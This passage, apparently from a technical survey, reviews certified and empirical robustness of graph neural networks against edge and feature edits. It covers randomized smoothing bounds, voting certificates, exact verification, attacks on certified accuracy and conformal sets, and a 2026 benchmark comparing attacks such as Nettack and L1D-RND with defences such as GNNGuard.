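Here f is the GNN and φ is the random editing, which deletes each existing edge in a copy with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with probability p₊. The certificate applies to the vote g, not to f on its own.

Suppose that p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0, the correct class wins 90 per cent of the votes, and an attacker deletes one edge. That edge survives in 60 per cent of the copies of the clean graph. In the worst case, the GNN votes correctly on all of these, and the other 30 percentage points of the correct vote come from the 40 per cent of copies without the edge. With p₊ = 0, copies of the edited graph never contain the edge, so the correct class still wins at least 30/40, or 75 per cent, of their votes. This is more than half, so the prediction is certified against any single deletion.

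For r deletions and a correct vote share of p, the same argument gives a lower bound of

$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r}}$$

With two deletions, the bound in the example is 1 − 0.1/0.16 = 37.5 per cent, so there is no certificate.

When p₊ is above zero, the calculation groups the random copies by how many of the attacked node pairs the noise has flipped. There are only r + 1 groups for r edits, however large the graph is. An earlier method for other kinds of data would have needed up to n⁴ groups for a graph with n nodes.

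With two classes, the vote shares alone can't give a better bound. But a real GNN is unlikely to be the least robust function that fits those shares, so many uncertified predictions may also be robust.

Running the GNN on every possible edited copy of the graph is infeasible, so Bojchevski and colleagues draw a million randomly edited copies and use a confidence interval for the vote share. Each certificate therefore holds with 99 per cent confidence. They also train the GNN on randomly edited inputs so that it stays accurate despite the noise. Certifying all test nodes in Cora ML took less than 25 minutes.

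### Why additions are harder to certify

If p₊ = 0, copies of the clean graph never contain an edge that the attacker adds. The vote on those copies therefore gives no information about how the GNN classifies graphs with that edge, so the proof must assume that the GNN misclassifies every copy that contains it. After r additions, a fraction p₋ʳ of the attacked graph's copies contain none of the new edges, so the correct class is guaranteed only p · p₋ʳ of the vote.

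The table shows the share of the vote that the correct class must exceed for a certificate, according to these two bounds:

| Edits | Deletions, p₋ = 0.4 | Deletions, p₋ = 0.8 | Additions, p₋ = 0.4 | Additions, p₋ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | impossible | 62.5% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 68.0% | impossible | 78.1% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 74.4% | impossible | 97.7% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 79.5% | impossible | impossible |

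A confident model can be certified against many edge deletions, but the number of additions that can be certified is limited even when the vote is unanimous. Certifying ten additions would require p₋, the probability of deleting each edge, to be above 0.93, so the GNN would have to classify nodes with more than nine tenths of the edges missing.

Raising p₊ would help because some copies would then contain the attacker's edge, but a sparse graph has so many missing edges that this would also add too many random ones. In Cora ML, p₊ = 0.01 would give each node about 28 random neighbours, while the average node has about six real ones. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues set p₊ to 0.00002 and p₋ to 0.4, which adds about 90 edges to their version of the graph and deletes about 3,400 of its 8,416. At these rates, the correct class must lose fewer than about 17 votes in a million for the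 prediction to be certified against one added edge.

Certifying robustness is difficult partly because many predictions on sparse graphs are not robust. Adding a single edge would flip them, so no method can certify them.

Bojchevski and colleagues show their results for edges only in charts. They conclude that none of the three GNNs they tested is really robust to edge changes, and that additions are the hardest case. They do give average certified budgets for changes to node features in Cora ML, where an addition or deletion means that a word appears in or disappears from a paper's features:

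| Noise | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ = 0.1, p₋ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Edges were generally harder to certify than features. Using separate probabilities for additions and deletions clearly helps, and Bojchevski and colleagues report that it helps more for edges than for features. The average of 2.14 additions in the last row is consistent with the limit of three in the previous table, since the same bounds apply to features.

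Certificates against deletions can also help with attacks that add edges. A defender under an evasion attack usually has only the edited graph. If the attacker added three edges, deleting them would restore the clean graph. A certificate for three deletions, computed on the edited graph, therefore proves that the additions did not change the prediction.

### Certificates for hundreds of edits

A different kind of voting certificate covers much larger budgets. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides the edges among many subgraphs with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each edge to exactly one subgraph. The GNN classifies the target node in every subgraph, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote.

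If one class has 70 votes and the next has 20, the winner stays the same after 24 edits, which can at worst change the count to 46 against 44. This guarantee involves no random sampling and has no margin of error. In general, a lead of m votes protects against fewer than m/2 edits, or up to m/2 if the winning class also wins ties.

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70 per cent for node classification with 200 edited edges. A second version of the method assigns all of a node's outgoing connections to the same subgraph, so an injected node counts as one edit however many edges it has. Its certified accuracy is similar for a total of 200 edited edges and nodes. They also tested the method on a network of Amazon products with two million nodes.

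Attacks on an ordinary GCN often need to change only a single edge per node. EvA, an evolutionary attack, needed about one edit for each additional error on Cora ML. A certificate for 200 edits at every node covers far more than these attacks need, but it involves a trade-off.

Surviving 200 edits requires a lead of at least 400 votes, and therefore at least 400 subgraphs. A node with four neighbours has an edge in at most four of those subgraphs. In the other 396 or more, it is isolated, so the GNN has to classify it from its own features alone.

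If a prediction stays the same under any 200 edge changes, it also stays the same when all the node's edges are deleted, provided there are no more than 200. The classifier must therefore give the same answer from the node's own features alone, which are all that an MLP uses. A certified accuracy of 70 per cent is useful only if it exceeds the accuracy of an MLP trained on the same labels, or if the voting classifier is more accurate than the MLP when there is no attack.

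*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the same counting argument to poisoning. Its guarantee covers changes to the training graph, and the number of changes it allows is again up to about half the winning class's lead.

### Checking every permitted edit

Exact verification determines whether an existing GNN is robust, and returns a harmful edit if it is not. It does not require a new classifier, as voting certificates do. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents an exact verifier called GNNev.

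GNNev translates the GNN, the permitted edits and the budget into a system of equations and inequalities. It then adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one, and uses a solver to search for a solution. Any solution describes an edited graph on which the attack succeeds. If no solution exists, the prediction is robust to all permitted edits within the budget.

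To save time, GNNev first calculates the range of values that each hidden feature can take. Suppose a node averages over three neighbours with values of 1, 2 and 6, and the attacker may delete one edge. The average can range from 1.5 to 4, because the attacker must leave at least two neighbours. A calculation that ignored this limit would give a range of 1 to 6. GNNev then gives the solver only the last layer and these ranges. If the solver finds no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again.

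The program handles GNNs that combine neighbours by sum, mean or maximum. It covers added edges, deleted edges and changed features, with budgets for the whole graph and for single nodes. Liu and colleagues tested three-layer models on one processor core, allowing up to five minutes per prediction. With two deletions on Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, average times were 8 seconds for sum, 20 for maximum and 32 for mean. Their published counts imply that about 72 per cent of predictions were robust with sum or maximum, but only 44 per cent with mean.

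Run time depends more on a node's surroundings than on the size of the whole graph. The largest graph, a network of Yelp reviews, has 45,954 nodes, and a network of Amazon users has 11,944. On each, Liu and colleagues verified 1,000 correctly classified nodes with at most 200 other nodes within three steps. This limit probably excluded many typical users in the Amazon network, which has about 29 edges per node. Verifying the classification of a whole graph is harder because it depends on every node. On a set of protein graphs that average only 33 nodes, GNNev settled 152 of 600 cases within the time limit for five deletions.

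The verification of edge changes is exact only for edges that the user lists as editable. The list can include every existing edge, so it can cover all deletions. For additions, Liu and colleagues sampled one missing edge per node in the four larger networks. A node in Cora has about 2,700 possible new neighbours, so a proof of robustness with this list omits nearly all the edges an attacker would consider. Run time grows quickly as the list gets longer. A later verifier, RobLight, is faster, according to Liu and colleagues, but handles only edge changes.

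Even with these restrictions, GNNev found many weaknesses. Most nodes that lost robustness as the budget grew lost it within three edge changes. In one case from the Amazon network, adding a single edge made the model classify a fraudulent user as legitimate.

Changes to features were also effective on the fraud datasets. For GNNs that use mean aggregation, changing one feature within the range found in the data could flip up to 75.8 per cent of the tested predictions. Username length is especially easy to change, and allowing any length from 1 to 10 was enough to flip 29.1 per cent of the tested predictions on Amazon. A defence designed only for edge changes would not cover these attacks.

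### Attacking the share of certified nodes

An attacker can make a certificate less useful without disproving it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this with EvA, an attack that reduced the share of nodes that randomized smoothing can certify. EvA needs no gradients, so it can directly minimize that share.

EvA targeted an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora ML, with p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.4. The certificate covered up to three edge deletions and no additions. With a budget of 5 per cent, EvA reduced certified accuracy below the accuracy of an MLP.

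The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking it on labelled nodes would not reveal the attack. This can happen because, under the bounds above and at these noise levels, a node needs about 96.8 per cent of the votes to be certified against three deletions. An attacker who lowers a node's share from 98 to 95 per cent removes the certificate without coming close to changing the prediction.

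Certificates remain correct under the attack. A certificate computed on the clean graph covers every graph within three deletions of it, but EvA's much larger budget takes the graph outside that range. A certificate computed on the edited graph covers graphs close to the edited one, so it may certify a wrong prediction if the attacker has already changed the class. The attack reduces the number of nodes for which the defender can prove anything, and a defender who uses certificates to decide which predictions to trust would have to send many more predictions for manual review.

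### Attacking conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes rather than one, and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The defender takes some labelled nodes that were not used for training and finds a threshold that the true class's score exceeds for 90 per cent of them. The set for a new node contains every class that scores above this threshold.

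The guarantee requires the labelled nodes and the new nodes to be exchangeable, which roughly means that there is no systematic difference between the two groups. Akhondzadeh and colleagues broke this condition by editing edges so that the attacked nodes' scores differed from those used to set the threshold. The attacker didn't need to know which labelled nodes the defender would choose, because optimising against the whole pool they were drawn from was enough.

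On Cora ML, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the true class) fell quickly as the budget grew, though more slowly for an adversarially trained GCN. With a different objective, EvA made the sets larger. A set that contains nearly every class is almost useless to the user, even if it includes the true class.

A smoothing certificate holds under every edit within its budget, whereas the coverage guarantee for conformal sets assumes that nobody has manipulated the new nodes. If an attacker has done so, sets with a nominal coverage of 90 per cent may contain the true class much less often.

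## How do attacks and defences compare under the same conditions?

Most of the figures so far come from experiments with different target nodes, budgets and tuning, so results from different papers can't be compared directly. Benchmarks remove these differences by running many attacks and defences through one procedure. In a large 2026 benchmark on citation networks, GNNGuard reduced the damage from single-edge attacks far more than eight other defences did, but the attackers did not take GNNGuard into account.

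An earlier benchmark, *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), set rules for what attackers and defenders could know and do, offered datasets of several sizes, and kept public leaderboards. According to Ngo and colleagues, it focused on global evasion attacks and did not cover attacks on single nodes, poisoning, or the difference between homophilous and heterophilous graphs. Their benchmark covers all three but leaves out global attacks, certificates and graphs that change over time.

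### What the 2026 benchmark compares

Ngo and colleagues trained models 453,461 times, including 354,501 times to tune the settings. Their abstract mentions seven attacks and eight defences, but the experiments cover six published attacks, one simple baseline and nine defences. The count of eight apparently omits NoisyGNN, whose results are in separate tables.

The published attacks include Nettack, PGD and PR-BCD. FGA follows the gradient of a surrogate GCN, SGA does the same within a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack speeds up Nettack by limiting the search to nodes in certain structural positions. The baseline is L1D-RND.

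Earlier sections covered six of the defences: Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard, GARNET, GRAND, RGCN and RUNG. ElasticGNN smooths features across edges but tolerates large differences across a few of them. GCORN constrains the weight matrices to limit how much a change in the input can grow, and NoisyGNN adds random noise to the hidden features. The four undefended models are a GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combines several ways of aggregating neighbours.

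For each of five random splits of the data, Ngo and colleagues tuned every model on the clean graph and trained it three times. Each time, they picked 50 test nodes that the model classified correctly and attacked them one by one, so each figure for the smaller networks covers 750 attacks. They measured evasion by testing the frozen model on the edited graph, then measured poisoning by retraining the model on that graph. The attacker planned the edits on an undefended surrogate model, except in one small experiment described below.

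The misclassification rate is the share of these targets that the model gets wrong after the attack. It excludes errors on the clean graph, so a model that does not use the edges scores a perfect 0 per cent under evasion, even if it is inaccurate.

### One changed edge

The table shows misclassification rates under evasion when the attacker could change one edge.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GNNGuard |
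|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.20% | 6.27% | 15.20% | 4.67% | 10.93% | 6.53% |
| FGA | 27.87% | 6.67% | 25.47% | 3.33% | 35.60% | 3.60% |
| Nettack | 29.60% | 6.80% | 28.13% | 4.67% | 33.73% | 2.93% |
| PGD | 29.33% | 6.80% | 25.47% | 3.07% | 34.13% | 2.53% |
| PR-BCD | 32.13% | 8.13% | 34.53% | 3.07% | 29.60% | 4.27% |
| SGA | 26.27% | 8.40% | 23.47% | 4.00% | 34.27% | 3.47% |
| GOttack | 28.53% | 8.40% | 25.60% | 4.67% | 35.87% | 3.07% |

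GNNGuard cut the success of every published attack by more than two thirds. Most of the differences between attacks against GNNGuard are smaller than the variation between runs, so their ranking is almost meaningless.

PR-BCD was the strongest attack on the GCN in Cora and Citeseer, but its surrogate was also a GCN, and it lost much of this advantage against other kinds of model. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', was the hardest undefended model to attack. Under Nettack, it misclassified an average of 44.8 per cent of targeted nodes across the three networks and budgets of one to five edges, compared with 51.2 per cent for the GCN.

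### The other defences and larger budgets

The next table covers all nine defences on Cora, again under evasion. The first column of figures averages the results of the seven attacks with one edge, and the other two show the results for Nettack and L1D-RND with four edges.

| Model | All attacks, one edge | Nettack, four edges | L1D-RND, four edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7% | 62.1% | 32.9% |
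| RGCN | 26.8% | 60.1% | 33.9% |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7% | 60.3% | 40.8% |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5% | 49.9% | 20.9% |
| GCORN | 22.3% | 38.4% | 31.3% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8% | 51.3% | 28.5% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| RUNG | 18.6% | 40.1% | 31.3% |
| GRAND | 16.3% | 48.1% | 71.1% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 20.4% | 17.2% |

RGCN gave no protection on average, as in the 2022 adaptive tests. GNNGuard was still clearly the best defence with four edges, although Nettack's success rate against it had risen from 6.8 to 20.4 per cent.

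A defence's worst result is more informative than its average over attacks, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. GRAND has the second-best average on Cora because the six published attacks made it misclassify at most 14.4 per cent of targets with one edge. But L1D-RND made it misclassify 34.1 per cent with one edge and 63.5 per cent with two. The strongest single-edge attack did slightly more damage to GRAND than to the undefended GCN.

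Some entries look unreliable. With four edges, L1D-RND has identical averages and standard deviations for GCORN and RUNG on both Cora and Citeseer, which may be a copying error. On Pubmed, FGA and PGD never caused NoisyGNN to misclassify a target, even with five edges, while L1D-RND succeeded on 31.1 per cent of targets with one edge, so the FGA and PGD runs probably failed. RUNG and GCORN have no results on Pubmed because their runs exceeded the benchmark's limit of 120 hours.

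Ngo and colleagues conclude that poisoning is generally easier to defend against than evasion, but their detailed results don't support this. When attacks changed one edge, all nine defences had higher average misclassification rates after poisoning than under evasion on both Cora and Citeseer.

### How L1D-RND works

L1D-RND uses no gradients, surrogate, labels or predictions. For each edit, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge at the target:

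- To add an edge, the attacker draws a random sample of nodes that aren't connected to the target and picks the one with the most neighbours.
- To delete an edge, the attacker draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each one, the attacker adds up the absolute values of its features and those of its own neighbours, and disconnects the neighbour with the largest total.

This makes L1D-RND a restricted black-box attack, like GF-Attack. With one edge, L1D-RND caused the GCN to misclassify 13 per cent of the targets in Cora, while GF-Attack reduced a GCN's accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent of its original value. The targets were different, so the comparison is rough, but GF-Attack's eigenvalue calculations seem to gain little over random choice and a preference for hubs. L1D-RND processed 50 targets in Cora in 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

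The preference for hubs helps to explain why L1D-RND is weak against an ordinary GCN, which gives less weight to neighbours with many links. In the first section's example, a new neighbour that had one link before the attack got a weight of 0.26. With 99 links before the attack, its weight would have been only 1/√(5 × 101) = 0.04.

It is less clear why hubs do so much damage to GRAND. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are designed for carefully optimised edits and may not generalise to simpler ones. In their ablation, a version of L1D-RND that only added edges often did at least as much damage as the full version. Whatever the reason, researchers should test a new defence against an attack like this, which needs little computation, as well as against sophisticated ones.

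### Why GNNGuard looks strong here

An attacker who plans edits against an undefended GCN doesn't account for GNNGuard's similarity cut-off, so often adds an edge between the target and a very dissimilar node. GNNGuard then drops that edge, and an attacker allowed only one edit can't make another. The adaptive attacks from 2022 use edits that the cut-off doesn't stop.

The two studies agree where they measured similar things. In the 2022 experiments, GNNGuard also scored highest on Cora against edits designed for an undefended GCN. Its advantage shrank to about two percentage points of accuracy only when attackers took it into account. Ngo and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks because they want to test a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's method. Their results support GNNGuard's effectiveness against attackers who don't know about it, and don't contradict the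 evidence that informed attackers can get past it.

They ran one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD that optimises its edits directly against the defended model, but only on ElasticGNN and RGCN. They found only marginal differences between it and the version that uses a fixed surrogate. On Cora, however, the fixed version did more damage to RGCN at every budget. With a budget of two edges in the evasion setting, RGCN misclassified 58.0 per cent of the targets under the fixed version and 49.3 per cent under the adaptive one.

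If an adaptive attack does less damage than edits planned on a GCN, it isn't working properly, so the small differences don't show that knowing the defence gives an attacker little advantage. The experiment also provides no evidence about GNNGuard, which drops edges below a similarity cut-off, because neither ElasticGNN nor RGCN does this.

### The effect of target selection and tuning

Many studies copy Nettack's choice of targets: the ten nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues instead use ten nodes from each of four groups (highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin), plus ten at random. This selection lowered misclassification rates on undefended models by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The largest change was a fall of 26.9 points, for PGD evasion attacks with three edges against a GCN on Pubmed.

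Attacks succeed much less often on nodes with more neighbours. Under evasion on Cora, the misclassification rate, averaged over three attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD) and the four undefended models, was 88 per cent for nodes with one neighbour, 61 per cent for five, 31 per cent for ten and 18 per cent for fifteen. The rate declined similarly on Citeseer.

The ten best-connected nodes make up a fifth of the targets but only about 0.5 per cent of the test nodes in Cora, so including these hubs doesn't make the overall rate a better estimate for a typical node. An operator would learn more from the rates at each degree than from an average over any chosen mix of targets.

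Target selection changed the attacks' scores much more than their ranking. Under evasion, none of the seven attacks moved more than 1.33 places in average rank on any undefended model. On the GCN, Nettack rose 1.2 places, while FGA and PGD each fell one place.

Tuning had a larger effect on the ranking of attacks. On GIN and GraphSAGE under evasion, L1D-RND, a simple baseline, ranked about two and a half places lower against tuned models than against models with fixed settings. A researcher who skipped tuning could therefore conclude that L1D-RND nearly matches the published attacks on these models.

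Tuning on clean data doesn't consistently make a model more robust. Under poisoning, SGA's success against GIN on Cora and Citeseer was about 15 points higher when the model was tuned. On Pubmed, tuning GraphSAGE lowered Nettack's success with five edges under evasion by 18 points. A model tuned for the best validation accuracy may rely on the edges more or less than one with default settings, and validation on a clean graph doesn't measure this.

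### Heterophilous graphs

Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. In evasion attacks limited to one edge, PR-BCD caused the GCN to misclassify 69.9 per cent of target nodes in Squirrel and 58.0 per cent in Chameleon, far more than in the citation networks. The rates for Nettack were only 1.9 and 3.1 per cent, and hardly rose when it could change more edges.

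These results weaken the argument from the first section that attacks look strong mainly because benchmark graphs are sparse. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node, compared with about two in Cora, yet editing a single edge often changed the prediction. High degree helps when many neighbours support the correct class, but in a heterophilous graph they may not.

RUNG had the most consistent results of the defences compared here. Under evasion, no attack that changed one edge caused RUNG to misclassify more than 2.7 per cent of the targets. Under poisoning, the rate was as high as 20.5 per cent.

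Ngo and colleagues correctly name RUNG as the best defence on heterophilous graphs. In an appendix, however, they describe RUNG and GRAND as deteriorating on these graphs because attacks against them succeed much less often than on the citation networks. A lower attack success rate means the defence is doing better.

GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon, so its rate was zero for every attack and budget. Edits could no longer change its predictions, but those predictions also made no use of the graph. In Squirrel, four of the attacks had the same rate of 35.73 per cent at every budget, before and after retraining. These rates didn't vary with the number of edits, so they can't measure the effect of the edits, and GNNGuard's results on these two networks provide little evidence about its robustness.

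### A larger graph

Most of the attacks took too long or needed too much memory on Ogbn-Arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 nodes. FGA, for example, would need more than 100 gigabytes to store the full adjacency matrix. Nettack took about 21 minutes to make a single edit, while SGA took about half a second after training its surrogate. Only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND could complete the evaluation. It used one split of the data and covered only GCN and GraphSAGE, so there are no results for defended models.

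Misclassification rates under evasion were as follows:

| Attack | GCN, one edge | GCN, five edges | GraphSAGE, one edge | GraphSAGE, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |

A large graph therefore doesn't protect individual nodes from local attacks. SGA made the GCN misclassify a larger share of targets in this graph than in Cora, where changing one edge per target caused 26.3 per cent to be misclassified. SGA is fast because it considers only the part of the graph around the target, which largely determines the prediction.

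### Which edges an attacker can change

A budget limits how many edges the attacker may change but usually not which ones. All the attacks in the benchmark may delete genuine edges as well as add new ones, but in practice many attackers, such as the author of a paper in a citation network, can only add them. Adding some edges, such as friendships on a social network, also requires another person's consent.

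Such limits affect attacks differently. An attacker who can only add edges can still do most of the damage, since additions are usually more effective than deletions. The edges L1D-RND tends to add are also easy to create in a citation network, where anyone can cite a famous paper, but harder in a social network, where a celebrity would have to accept a friend request.

Apart from L1D-RND, the attacks in the benchmark need the graph, the features and enough labels to train a surrogate. Few attackers would have all of these unless the network is public. A more realistic test would limit each attacker to the edges they could create or delete and the part of the graph they could see. GNNGuard might do worse in such a test if attackers could also choose a new account's features, because they could make the account resemble its neighbours.

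### When the prediction ought to change

Edges are evidence about a node's class, so adding enough of them can make another class more likely, yet robustness tests usually treat any changed prediction as an error. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studies this problem with graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a random process that draws each node's features according to its class and connects nodes with probabilities that depend on their classes. Because the process is known, one can calculate the prediction of the Bayes classifier, which is the best possible prediction, for every node.

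In a simple version with two equally large classes, two nodes of the same class are connected with probability p and two nodes of different classes with probability q. If the neighbours' classes are known, and we ignore the small effect of missing edges, the odds that a node belongs to class 1 are

$$\frac{P(\text{class 1})}{P(\text{class 2})} = \text{feature odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{s-o}$$

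where s is the number of neighbours in class 1 and o the number in class 2. Suppose that p is four times q, the features favour class 1 by 2 to 1, and the node has three neighbours in class 1. The odds are 2 × 4³, or 128 to 1. Each added neighbour from class 2 divides the odds by 4. After three additions they are still 2 to 1 in favour of class 1, but after four they are 2 to 1 in favour of class 2.

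A model that keeps predicting class 1 after the fourth addition looks robust in an ordinary test but is ignoring relevant evidence. The paper calls this over-robustness and measures it as

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}$$

where R(f) is the conventional robustness of model f, and R(f, g) is the part that remains when only edits that preserve the prediction of the Bayes classifier g count. If we measure robustness by the number of added edges a model withstands, a model that withstands eight in the example has an R(f) of 8. Only three of those additions preserve the Bayes classifier's prediction, so R(f, g) is 3 and the over-robustness is 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63.

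The 2026 benchmark allows up to five edits regardless of degree, so an attacker can add five neighbours from another class to a node that had only one. Some of the high misclassification rates at low-degree nodes may therefore reflect a reasonable response to the edited graph. GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon, however, is a clear candidate for over-robustness, since no change to the edges could have changed its predictions.

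The Bayes classifier in this argument assumes that the edges come from the ordinary process that generated the graph, but an attacker's edges don't. A fraudulent account that reviews ten popular products is still fraudulent, and a model that continues to flag it is correct. If ten established customers independently choose to trade with the account, those links are better evidence that it is honest. How much new edges should change a prediction therefore depends on who was able to create them, which the adjacency matrix alone doesn't record.
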